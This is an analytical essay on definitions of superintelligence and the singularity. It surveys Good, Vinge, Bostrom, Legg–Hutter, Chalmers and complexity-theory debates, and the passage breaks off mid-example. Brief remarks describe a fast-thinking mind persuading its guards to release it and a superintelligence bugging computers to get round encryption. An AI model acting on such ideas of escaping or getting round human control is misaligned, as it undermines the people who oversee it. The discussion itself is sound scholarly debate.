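The British statistician Irving John Good worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Vinge and Chalmers later quoted this definition.

The definition is demanding because "all" leaves no exceptions. A machine that far surpassed everyone at mathematics and medicine but wrote mediocre poetry would not qualify. The machine must also beat the best physicist at physics and the best poet at poetry, which no single person can do. But the definition still compares the machine with people, so failing to answer a question that nobody can answer does not put it behind anyone.

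Good used his definition to argue that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument only requires a machine that designs machines better than people do. Such a machine could set off the explosion even if it wrote mediocre poetry and so didn't meet Good's definition.

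### Three meanings of "singularity"

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology approaching an "essential singularity", beyond which human life as we know it could not continue. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered the creation of intelligence greater than ours essential to the singularity, whether it came through computers, networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

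Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is like ours but much faster. If you were a prisoner who thought a million times faster than your guards, you would probably find a way to talk them into releasing you. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, although Vinge found it hard to say what. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight, an example Walsh later borrowed.

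In 2010 Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, turned Good's idea into an explicit argument:

1. There will be AI, meaning machines with human-level intelligence, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than people.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is as far beyond people as people are beyond some much simpler animal.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, by which he meant within centuries.

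Each step has the condition "absent defeaters", since a disaster or a decision to stop could prevent it. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers defined a singularity as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one.

Vinge defines the singularity by what people can predict, whereas Chalmers defines it by how fast intelligence grows. If machines took 500 years to become superintelligent, the result might be just as hard to predict, but it wouldn't be a singularity in Chalmers's sense.

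The third meaning is mathematical. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that only hyperbolic growth produces a literal singularity, which is infinite growth in a finite time. A quantity that doubles every year never becomes infinite, but if the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues note that people now call any very fast takeoff a singularity, and that in finite systems something usually slows growth long before it gets near infinity.

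### Better than the best, or better than everyone together

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. This became the usual kind of definition. "Practically every" is more lenient than Good's "all", so an intellect that was mediocre at poetry might still qualify. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This definition drops the comparison with the best humans and doesn't specify which humans it means instead.

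In 1998 Bostrom denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but they are worse than one person at many other tasks. For example, you can't have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Since he compared machines with individual brains, a machine could meet his 1998 definition even if the world's physicists, working together, were still better at physics.

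In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) define intelligence without reference to humans, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it. Their formula for this definition gives each agent a score but doesn't specify what score would count as superintelligence.

In 2023 Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to measuring machines against people, in a paper known as "Levels of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine about as capable as a person across most mental tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the levels. A "competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th, and a "virtuoso" at the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone, and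 if it is also general, it counts as artificial superintelligence (ASI). The version of the scale in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) classes the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow.

Generality requires mental abilities, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticize the scale for treating systems as either narrow or general. They propose five levels of generality instead.

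The top level also sets no minimum margin. A machine that scored one point more than the best person on every test would count as superhuman, although it would hardly "far surpass" anyone. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a margin. It compares a machine with groups of experts on several families of tasks and divides the machine's average lead by the standard error, a measure of how much the lead could be due to chance. One suggested pass mark is a ratio of 2.

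But this tests only whether a lead is real, so a small lead can pass if there are enough tasks. Suppose the machine leads by 3 points on average over 100 tasks, and the individual leads have a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is 10 divided by the square root of 100, or 1, so the machine gets 3 and passes. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.1, so a lead of only 0.3 points also gets 3.

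In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together, and the second is much harder to beat.

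Genewein and colleagues require ASI to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly describes superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that no person or group of people can. Genewein and colleagues also say that ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physics and complexity theory limit every system.

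| Source | Compared with | Tasks | Margin | Must it answer questions no human can? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any one person | All intellectual activities | "Far surpass" | Not stated |
| Vinge, 1993 (strong superhumanity) | Human minds at any speed | Not specified | More than speed | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" | Not stated |
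| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Nobody | All computable environments | No threshold | No threshold |
| Chalmers, 2010 (AI++) | Humans | Intelligence in general | Far greater | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly exceeds" | Not stated |
| Levels of AGI, 2023 | Every human | Most mental tasks | Any | No |
| *Keep the Future Human*, 2023 | Any person or group | Intellectual feats | Beyond what they can do | Some |
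| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | All humans | Essentially all mental tasks | "Significantly" | Not stated |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Large groups of experts | Virtually all human activities | Reliably better, and faster | Not every question |

A machine that far surpassed every mathematician would presumably prove some things that no mathematician could. So a definition that requires a large margin over people may well imply that a superintelligence can answer some questions that people can't. But the argument against superintelligence works only if a superintelligence must answer all such questions, and none of these definitions implies that.

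### The Legg–Hutter formula

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that didn't depend on how well anyone else does. IQ is not like that. Testers set the average at 100, so if everyone became twice as good at the tests overnight, the average IQ would still be 100. This works for people, but machines may differ from each other by many orders of magnitude, and new ones appear all the time. Their formula is:

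Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, which could be a program, a dog or a person.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to what the agent does and gives it rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.
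- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. It is never more than 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This is called Kolmogorov complexity.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Σ_μ** means that you add up the weighted rewards for every environment whose behaviour a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance.
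- **Υ(π)** is the total, which is the agent's intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments. A specialist does perfectly in the most complex one and gets nothing in the others, while a generalist does moderately well in the two simple ones:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
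| C | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.001** | **0.078** |

The generalist scores 80 times as much. This is why Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score. It can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A formula with fourth powers also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but nobody would call 58 the intelligent guess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. One reason for doubt is that simple environments are not always the ones people care about. Under Legg and Hutter's weighting, noughts and crosses counts for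 far more than developing a vaccine because it is much simpler.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight and still add up to a finite score. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the range of tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of current and future human interest. That would make the measure more relevant to us but less absolute, because people would choose the tasks.

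The weights also depend on which programming language you use to measure complexity. Switching languages can change which of two agents ranks higher, though Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

### Why nothing can reach the top

The score is absolute in the sense that an agent's score doesn't depend on what other agents exist. But the scale doesn't include a threshold for superintelligence. The obvious threshold for an absolute standard is the highest possible score.

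Legg and Hutter identify AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, as the one that would score highest on their measure of intelligence. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has observed so far, giving more weight to simple ones. It then works through everything that might happen next and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K. The proof resembles the one about Decider and Contrary:

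1. Suppose a program could work out the complexity of any string of digits.
2. Use it to write a second program, which goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity of more than a million bits.
3. The second program is short, perhaps 10,000 bits.
4. So a program of 10,000 bits prints a string that no program of a million bits or less can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program can't exist.

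You can also turn Contrary into a game. For any program that chooses its moves by fixed rules, you can build an environment that contains a copy of those rules. The environment uses the copy to compute the program's next move, and gives a reward only for a different move. The program never gets a reward, while an agent that always makes a different move from the program's gets every reward.

If superintelligence required the maximum score, no ordinary computer could be superintelligent, however far ahead of people it was. But two machines below the maximum can still have different scores. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that rewards an agent for alternating between "up" and "down". A simple learner that doesn't take its own last move into account can't discover this, but one with a slightly longer memory can. The second learner can also exploit any pattern the first can, so we can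 tell, without calculating either score, that it scores higher in general. Such arguments are usually difficult for complicated agents, so Legg and Hutter suggest estimating their scores by testing them in a large sample of environments, with a version of K that a computer can calculate.

Nobody knows how people would score on this measure. Legg and Hutter think people would do well in very simple environments, but the human brain is quite specialised for information from the human senses, so people may not be far ahead of some learning programs. If people scored higher than any feasible machine could, that would prove something about them is not computable. Lucas and Penrose tried to reach a similar conclusion by logic alone.

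Even AIXI would not always be right. Legg and Hutter imagine someone who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. After twelve rounds any intelligent player would keep answering "Yes", but in the thirteenth the questioner, without warning, shoots anyone who does. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might answer "No" and survive. They see intelligence as choosing what is most likely to succeed given what you know. An agent with the highest possible score can still lack the information it needs, so even that score doesn't require an answer to every question.

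A literal singularity is also impossible on this scale. The weights of all the environments add up to at most 1, so no agent can score more than 1. If anything grew to infinity, it would have to be something other than the score, such as speed or the number of machines.

### One hundred questions

Suppose a test has 100 questions. A person answers 80 correctly. A machine answers the same 80 and 10 more, and neither can answer the last 10.

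Under a relative standard, the machine is ahead of this person on some questions and behind on none, but whether it is far enough ahead depends on the definition. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines a machine as superhuman if it outperforms people in at least one game, people never outperform it in any other, and experts never judge its play to be below average. If we treat each question as a game, the machine meets the first two conditions, and would have met them with a lead of only one answer. It would also pass the statistical test, because its average lead is 0.1 per question and the standard error is about 0.03.

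Good's "far surpass" is harder to apply, because the machine has only an eighth more right answers but half as many failures. The kind of questions the 10 extra ones are also matters. If they are long multiplications, a pocket calculator could answer them too. If they are famous conjectures that mathematicians have worked on for a century, most people would be very impressed.

The machine and the person both fail an absolute standard that requires all 100 answers. If even one of the last 10 questions is impossible to answer, every future machine will fail too, so we could never use this standard to identify a superintelligent machine. Lowering the pass mark to 85 would let the machine pass and not the person, but the natural reason to choose 85 is that the person can't score that high, which makes the standard relative.

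### How the human yardstick changes the result

Now give the same test to a panel of specialists. Suppose that together they answer the 80 questions, seven of the machine's extra 10, and four of the 10 that defeated it:

| Human yardstick | Right answers | How the machine compares with its 90 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 80 | Ahead on 10 questions, behind on none |
| Panel of specialists | 91 | Ahead on 3 questions, behind on 4 |
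| Idealised human who can carry out any program | At least 90 | Ahead on none |

The same machine has gone from clearly ahead to slightly behind. All of humanity would be even harder to beat, because it includes the panel and everyone else.

Human ability also depends on tools. Vinge thought in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good computer could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. Genewein and colleagues point out that what people can do therefore changes as their tools change. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then using it.

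Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for 10 years with the technology of 2010, and it must take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The date is somewhat arbitrary, but fixing it prevents the standard from rising whenever people get better tools. By contrast, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises "Levels of AGI" for having no set procedure for revising its levels or its choice of tests.

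Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, under which a machine is an ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. The machine in the example would not qualify, because the panel could raise its score from 90 to 94. They prefer their first definition, partly because using an ASI to produce things that people find worthwhile would still require people.

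The idealised human, who has unlimited time and paper, is the hardest standard for a machine to exceed. He can carry out any program by hand, including the machine's own, so with the same information he can produce every answer that it can. The machine would be much faster, but speed is no advantage over someone with unlimited time. So no ordinary computer, however powerful, can answer a wider range of questions than he can. Someone who insists on this standard can rule out superintelligence without testing any machine, but every real person would also fall far short of it.

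This idealised human also differs from the one in Gödel's disjunction, who had to *prove* his answers, not just run a program and accept the result. If we count only answers that people could prove for themselves, a machine might still answer questions the idealised human can't, because no one has ruled out a machine that proves more arithmetic than people ever could.

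## 2005 to 2024: unsolvable problems as an argument against the singularity

### Kurzweil and the Church–Turing objection

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of the singularity, answered his critics in a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He called one of their objections "the criticism from the Church–Turing thesis". It goes like this:

1. No Turing machine can solve certain problems.
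2. Turing machines can do whatever any other computer can do, so no computer can solve these problems.
3. People can solve them.
4. So machines will never match human intelligence.

Kurzweil rejected step 3. He replied that people are no better than machines at solving such problems "universally". People can make educated guesses in some cases, but so can machines, often more quickly.

Turing had made much the same reply in 1950. It has the same weakness, because it holds for real people but is only a conjecture about idealised ones. Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2*, also accepts that the Church–Turing thesis is a conjecture. He adds that no one has solved one of Turing's unsolvable problems, or at least proved that they had. But he takes the thesis to cover all human thought, whereas the usual version covers only systematic methods.

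This exchange is about whether machines can match people. The singularity also requires machines to improve very quickly, and later critics used unsolvable problems to argue that machines can't improve that quickly.

### Classes of computing power

In 2012 the American logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that belief in the singularity is unfounded, basing his argument on classes of computing power. Arguments of this type rank machines by what they could solve with unlimited time. A Turing machine can check whether a very long row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing ones, but a machine with a small fixed memory can't. Imaginary machines that could solve the halting problem rank above Turing machines. A better program never moves a computer up a class, because a Turing machine can already run every program. So if greater intelligence means a higher class, a computer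 that rewrites its own program will never become more intelligent.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a superintelligence must be in a higher computational class than people, which none of the definitions from Good onwards requires. A chess program for beginners and one that beats grandmasters can run on the same laptop, so they are in the same class, but one is much better at chess. These classes also ignore speed, so a supercomputer is in the same class as a clerk with unlimited time and paper.

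### What Walsh claimed and what Yampolskiy answered

One of Walsh's six arguments against the singularity is that even exponential improvements in computers are not enough to overcome computational complexity. By "singularity" he meant the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon exceeding ours by orders of magnitude.

For example, suppose a program finds the best order for a list of jobs by trying every order. Going from 20 jobs to 21 means trying 21 times as many orders. If computers double in speed every year, it takes more than four years before the program can handle the extra job in the same running time. Going from 100 jobs to 101 takes almost seven. Even with this exponential growth in speed, each additional job takes more years of progress than the last.

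Enormous computers don't help much either. Kurzweil estimated that the matter and energy in the solar system could support at least 10⁷⁰ calculations per second. A computer that fast, checking one combination per calculation, would take about a year to try every way of choosing which of 257 items to pack in a bag.

Walsh also pointed out that no growth in performance makes an undecidable problem decidable. Because shortcuts have limits too, he expected there to be problems that "even a super-human intelligence cannot solve well, even approximately".

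Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied to all six arguments. He had made similar ones in 2015, writing that no amount of intelligence can solve some problems. He still thought so in 2017, but said that solving undecidable problems is "not a requirement to qualify as superintelligent", and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

Yampolskiy is right about what the word "superintelligence" requires, but Walsh never said otherwise. Walsh expected superhuman machines within a few decades and denied only that there would be runaway growth in their intelligence, as Yampolskiy acknowledges at the start of his paper. So Yampolskiy's remark about undecidable problems answers a stronger claim than Walsh made, namely that a machine with unsolved problems can't be superintelligent.

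The remark about solvable problems is a better answer to Walsh. If there is always a harder problem that a machine can still solve, undecidability doesn't force the machine to stop improving. But each new problem might take it longer than the last, and then its intelligence wouldn't undergo runaway growth.

Walsh and Yampolskiy's exchange about diminishing returns has the same gap. Walsh gave the example of a machine whose gains halve each time, so that it never passes a fixed limit. Yampolskiy replied with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, whose terms also shrink but whose total eventually passes every number. The total grows slowly, however, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 10⁴³ to pass 100. If each term were the gain from a generation of machines that took a year to build, intelligence would grow without limit but not explosively. Yampolskiy also suggested that a machine might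 get better at finding improvements, in which case the gains need not shrink. That is possible, but neither man had much evidence about how the gains would change.

### Quantum computers and hypercomputers

Yampolskiy also claimed that most limits from complexity apply only to our current models of computing, and that machines could avoid them by switching to quantum computing or to hypercomputation, which means computing something that no Turing machine can.

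Quantum computers can't solve problems that are undecidable for ordinary computers. As *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) explains, an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although the simulation may take exponentially longer. Quantum computers can be much faster at some solvable problems, such as factoring large numbers, but nobody has found a fast quantum method for NP-hard problems. *Attack of the Glib Reductionists* suggests treating the absence of fast methods for such problems as a law of physics, like the impossibility of perpetual motion, since no known model of computation provides a counterexample. Such a law would also apply to human brains.

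Hypercomputation would solve undecidable problems, but nobody knows of a physical process that can perform it. Fox argues that there probably isn't one. As far as anyone knows, everything in the universe obeys quantum mechanics, a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and a Turing machine can simulate the quantum computer. Physicists may yet discover something that behaves differently, so this isn't a proof. But Yampolskiy's argument doesn't depend on hypercomputers if a superintelligence doesn't have to solve undecidable problems.

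### When even a good answer is out of reach

Walsh's strongest point is that, for some problems, even finding a good approximate answer can be intractable. This responds to an obvious objection to complexity arguments, that a machine needs only a good answer rather than the best one.

Walsh names no theorem, but a famous one is about a problem called MAX-3SAT. You get a long list of conditions, each about three different statements, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and you choose which statements are true so that as many conditions as possible hold.

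There are eight ways to choose true or false for three statements, and only one of them breaks any given condition. The example fails only if A is false, B is true and C is false. So if you toss a coin for every statement, each condition has a 7/8 chance of holding. With 800 conditions, 700 will hold on average, and a simple program can always find a choice at least that good. In 1997 the Swedish computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that no fast method, however clever, can guarantee any fixed share above 7/8, such as 88%, unless NP-hard problems have fast methods after all. This is true even for lists in which all the conditions can hold together.

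Some problems are probably hard to approximate even roughly. Suppose you have a list of the direct roads between 20 towns, and want to know whether a round trip along them can visit every town exactly once. You can turn this into a travelling salesman problem by treating each road as one mile long and each missing road as a million miles long. A trip that uses only real roads is then 20 miles long, and any other is more than a million. You could therefore find out whether the round trip exists by using any method that always finds a tour at most 1,000 times as long as the shortest. The same trick works for any number of towns, if you make the missing roads long enough. But the question about round trips is NP-complete, so if the usual conjecture is right, no fast method can guarantee even that rough an approximation.

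These results concern the worst cases, and the problem is much easier on ordinary maps. There, going from one town to another by way of a third is never shorter than going straight, so the trick with the million-mile roads doesn't work. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the American writer Gwern Branwen, mentions that people have used computers to find the shortest tour of 85,900 cities. They have also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

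So Walsh is right, at least if the conjecture holds, that a superhuman machine could not solve some kinds of problem well. The theorems don't establish how often it would meet such a problem, or whether people would do any better. In the experiments with knapsacks and tours, people showed no sign of being exempt from computational difficulty.

### Go, and the claim that complexity makes AI weak

Gwern was replying to writers who drew a stronger conclusion than Walsh. The technology writer Ramez Naam had argued that designing a mind twice as intelligent is probably much more than twice as hard. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, a machine with intelligence 2, doing twice the work of designers with intelligence 1, could only design a machine with intelligence √2. That is about 1.41, or 70% of its own intelligence, so there would be no runaway growth in intelligence.

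Gwern objected that the machine could copy itself, which gives 100%. Naam's model also assumes a fixed amount of computing. If the next improvement takes four times as much computing, a machine that can get four times as many computers can still make that improvement.

Gwern reconstructs the general argument roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that matter are NP-hard or otherwise very difficult.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
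3. So the best problem solver can handle only slightly larger ones than the rest.
4. This brings only slightly greater rewards, which make little difference in the long run.
5. So machines that are more intelligent than people will make little difference.

Gwern rejects nearly all of this. The tasks are difficult if you demand a method that always finds the exact answer, but people rarely need one. They can accept a good answer, use a method that usually works, or change the task. For example, a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor. Methods designed for exact answers often work well too. Gwern cites a program by the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen that turned a planning problem into a logic puzzle with nearly 20 million variables, compared with five in the puzzles Franco and colleagues gave people, and solved it in 14.5 seconds.

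Complexity theory describes how the work grows as a task gets larger, not how quickly anyone does it, so some solvers may be able to handle much larger tasks than others. If the work grows with the square of the size, a machine that is a million times faster can handle a task 1,000 times as large in the same time. If the work doubles with each extra item, the same machine can handle only about 20 more items, so the argument is stronger for problems of that kind.

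Gwern's best example is Go, which is computationally hard but which programs play much better than the best people. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold had mentioned that programs play chess and Go at superhuman levels, while suggesting that computationally hard problems would keep human mathematicians in work. On boards of unlimited size, working out who can win from a given Go position is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The standard board has 361 points, each of which can be empty, black or white, so there are up to about 10¹⁷² arrangements. Nobody has solved the game, which would mean knowing the best move in every position.

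Gwern debated the essay online with lazygraduatestudent, a commenter who studies complexity theory. The commenter thought that even a quantum computer made from the whole galaxy might not be able to work out who wins from a random Go position, and by how much, but that it wouldn't need to, because "if the task is hard, humans can't do it either". Gwern thought this answer was incomplete, since Naam could agree with it and conclude that machines and people are equally limited. That conclusion doesn't follow, because programs make fewer mistakes at Go than people do, even though neither can solve the game. According to a 2021 study that Gwern cites, professional players lose about 1.2% of their chance of winning with each move, so a program has plenty of room to beat them without playing perfectly.

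Small advantages can also add up. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at about 2882. Gwern calculates that the program would win about 94% of single games against Carlsen but 99.8% of five-game matches, counting draws as partial wins. Something similar may be true of brains. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and although Gwern suspects that each extra neuron added less intelligence than the one before, humans have changed the world far more than cats have.

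Some hard problems may protect people from a superintelligence. Lazygraduatestudent argued that properly built encryption could keep messages secret from one. Gwern replied that a superintelligence wouldn't have to break the encryption, because it could bug the computer or listen to someone typing. That is a good reply, but the machine would need access to the computer or the room, which people could try to prevent. An intractable problem can limit what a superintelligence can do without making it less superintelligent.

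Gwern's replies defeat the argument that complexity must make intelligent machines unimportant. They don't establish that machines would improve themselves at an accelerating rate.

### Slower progress beyond the human level

Lazygraduatestudent accepted that machines could far surpass people but doubted they would improve themselves quickly. If people took 50 years to build a machine that thinks as fast as they do, that machine might take 100 years to double the quality of its own design, even with much more computing power.

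The philosopher David Thorstad makes a fuller case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He points out that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, semiconductor research became 18 times less productive, and chips kept doubling in power only because companies spent much more on research. A single bottleneck can also limit overall progress. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can be cut to almost nothing but the last tenth can't be reduced, the program can become at most ten times as fast, however clever its designer is.

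These are good reasons to expect obstacles, but the chips also illustrate Gwern's point about resources. Research became less productive for over 40 years, yet growth stayed exponential because companies could afford to do more research. Self-improving machines might do the same for a while, though probably not forever.

Thorstad also cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But on the rating scale used for chess, an extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected score relative to the opponent's by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly when measured by rating and exponentially when measured by relative score. Walsh had made this point as a "quibble" about the idea of exponential growth in intelligence. We can't tell whether intelligence is growing exponentially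 without first specifying how to measure it.

None of this suggests that progress would stop at the human level. Walsh saw no reason to think human intelligence is close to any general limit, but also little reason to think such a limit must be far beyond us. Chess and Go programs kept improving after they had beaten the best people, even though exponential increases in computing power raised their ratings only linearly. Designing intelligent machines may prove harder than improving at games, and progress may be slow, but complexity theory gives no reason for it to stop at the level of the best human designer.

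### Recognising a superintelligence

Undecidability also limits anyone's ability to recognise a superintelligence from its program. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that no algorithm can determine, for every machine, whether it is intelligent. They relied on a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, known as Rice's theorem. If a property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property.

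For superintelligence, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that some programs are superintelligent and that this depends only on their outputs. Call one of them Sage. A program that never outputs anything is not superintelligent.
2. Suppose that another program, Judge, can tell from the text of any program whether it is superintelligent.
3. Take any program P. Write a new program that first runs P and then, if P stops, behaves exactly like Sage.
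4. If P stops, the new program is superintelligent. If P runs forever, the new program never outputs anything, so it isn't.
5. Judge could therefore tell you whether P stops, whatever P is. No program can solve the halting problem, so Judge can't exist.

Fox disputes the assumption that only outputs matter. He thinks we would consider ChatGPT less intelligent if it took a year to answer each query. A superintelligence that outperforms people at everything would also have to beat them at very fast chess. If speed counts, the proof no longer works, because P might run for a billion years before it stops, and the new program would then be too slow to count as superintelligent. Fox conjectures that speed is necessary, and concludes that superintelligence may be decidable after all.

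But adding a time limit isn't enough to make Judge possible. Suppose the new program runs P for just one step per letter of the question. If P has stopped by then, the new program outputs nonsense. Otherwise it answers as Sage would. This adds very little delay, so if P never stops, the new program is practically as good as Sage. If P stops after 1,000 steps, the new program outputs nonsense for every question longer than 1,000 letters. Judge could again be used to find out whether P stops, as long as a superintelligence has to do well on questions of every length.

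If the definition covers only questions up to a fixed length, with a time limit for each, the number of questions is finite. An algorithm with a list of acceptable answers could then, in principle, run the program on every question and mark the results. In practice, there would be far too many questions to ask them all, so testers would have to choose a sample. A relative standard can be limited in this way because no real person can read a question of unlimited length.

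In any case, people can test a particular system. As Fox points out, Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about every program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from reaching the right conclusion about one program. People had Go programs play the best players and found that some could win, without needing a general method for recognising good Go programs. Such tests leave some doubt about untested situations, as examinations do for people.

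Rice's theorem also gives no reason to think that superintelligence is impossible, because the proof assumes that a superintelligent program exists. If none existed, Judge would be easy to write, since it could output "no" every time.

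## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over whether people are general problem solvers

Most definitions of superintelligence compare machines with people, and writers on AI often treat people as the standard example of a general problem solver. In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether people are general problem solvers. If they aren't, a machine could beat people at everything they do and still fail at most possible tasks.

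### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks that people are highly specialised and that their apparent generality is "simply an illusion". He said that we "suck" at chess, for example, because we don't have enough memory to explore all the possible lines of play. Fast Company (2025) quotes him as saying that we are general only in "the problems that we can imagine", and that there are many others we can't imagine. He had already told an audience in Paris that Meta disliked the term AGI because human intelligence is "quite specialized" (Language Log, *AMI not AGI?*).

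Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that, in theory, a general system can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, and that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine. He also found it amazing that people could invent chess, let alone the 747, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk agreed.

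LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about words, according to a news report on the trading platform Webull. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He accepted that the brain is Turing complete in theory, meaning it can carry out any computation, but said it is highly inefficient at most computations.

Hassabis and LeCun disagree less about the facts than they seem to, because Hassabis is describing an idealised human and LeCun a real one. With unlimited time and paper, a person could run the best chess program by hand, but in an ordinary game she would run out of time before working out the first move.

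But Hassabis made a claim about learning, which is harder than following instructions. Contrary's trick works against learners too. For any program that always predicts the next digit in a series of 0s and 1s, another program can print a series that makes every prediction wrong, however much time, memory and data the first one has. So no fixed program can learn everything computable just by watching. If the brain is approximately a Turing machine, people can't either. Hassabis could reply that a teacher might tell the learner the rule. That's true, but then the teacher has already done the hard part, which is finding the rule.

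The philosopher Kenny Easwaran raised another doubt in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* A universal Turing machine can do whatever any other Turing machine can, if you give it the other machine's program, but it is usually much slower. If intelligence includes speed, the universal machine may be much less intelligent than the one it imitates. The intelligence might also be in the program rather than in the machine that runs it.

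Fast Company mentions a simpler, common objection to LeCun's claim, that people can be generalists without being the best at every task, especially compared with something like a calculator. A family doctor is a generalist even though, for every illness she treats, some specialist knows more than she does. LeCun can deny that people are general only by requiring a general intelligence to solve something like all possible problems.

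### When all problems count equally

A theorem about all possible problems seems to support him. Suppose a forager sorts mushrooms by colour and by whether they have spots. She has learned about three of the four kinds:

| | Spotted | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Poisonous | Poisonous |
| Brown | Edible | ? |

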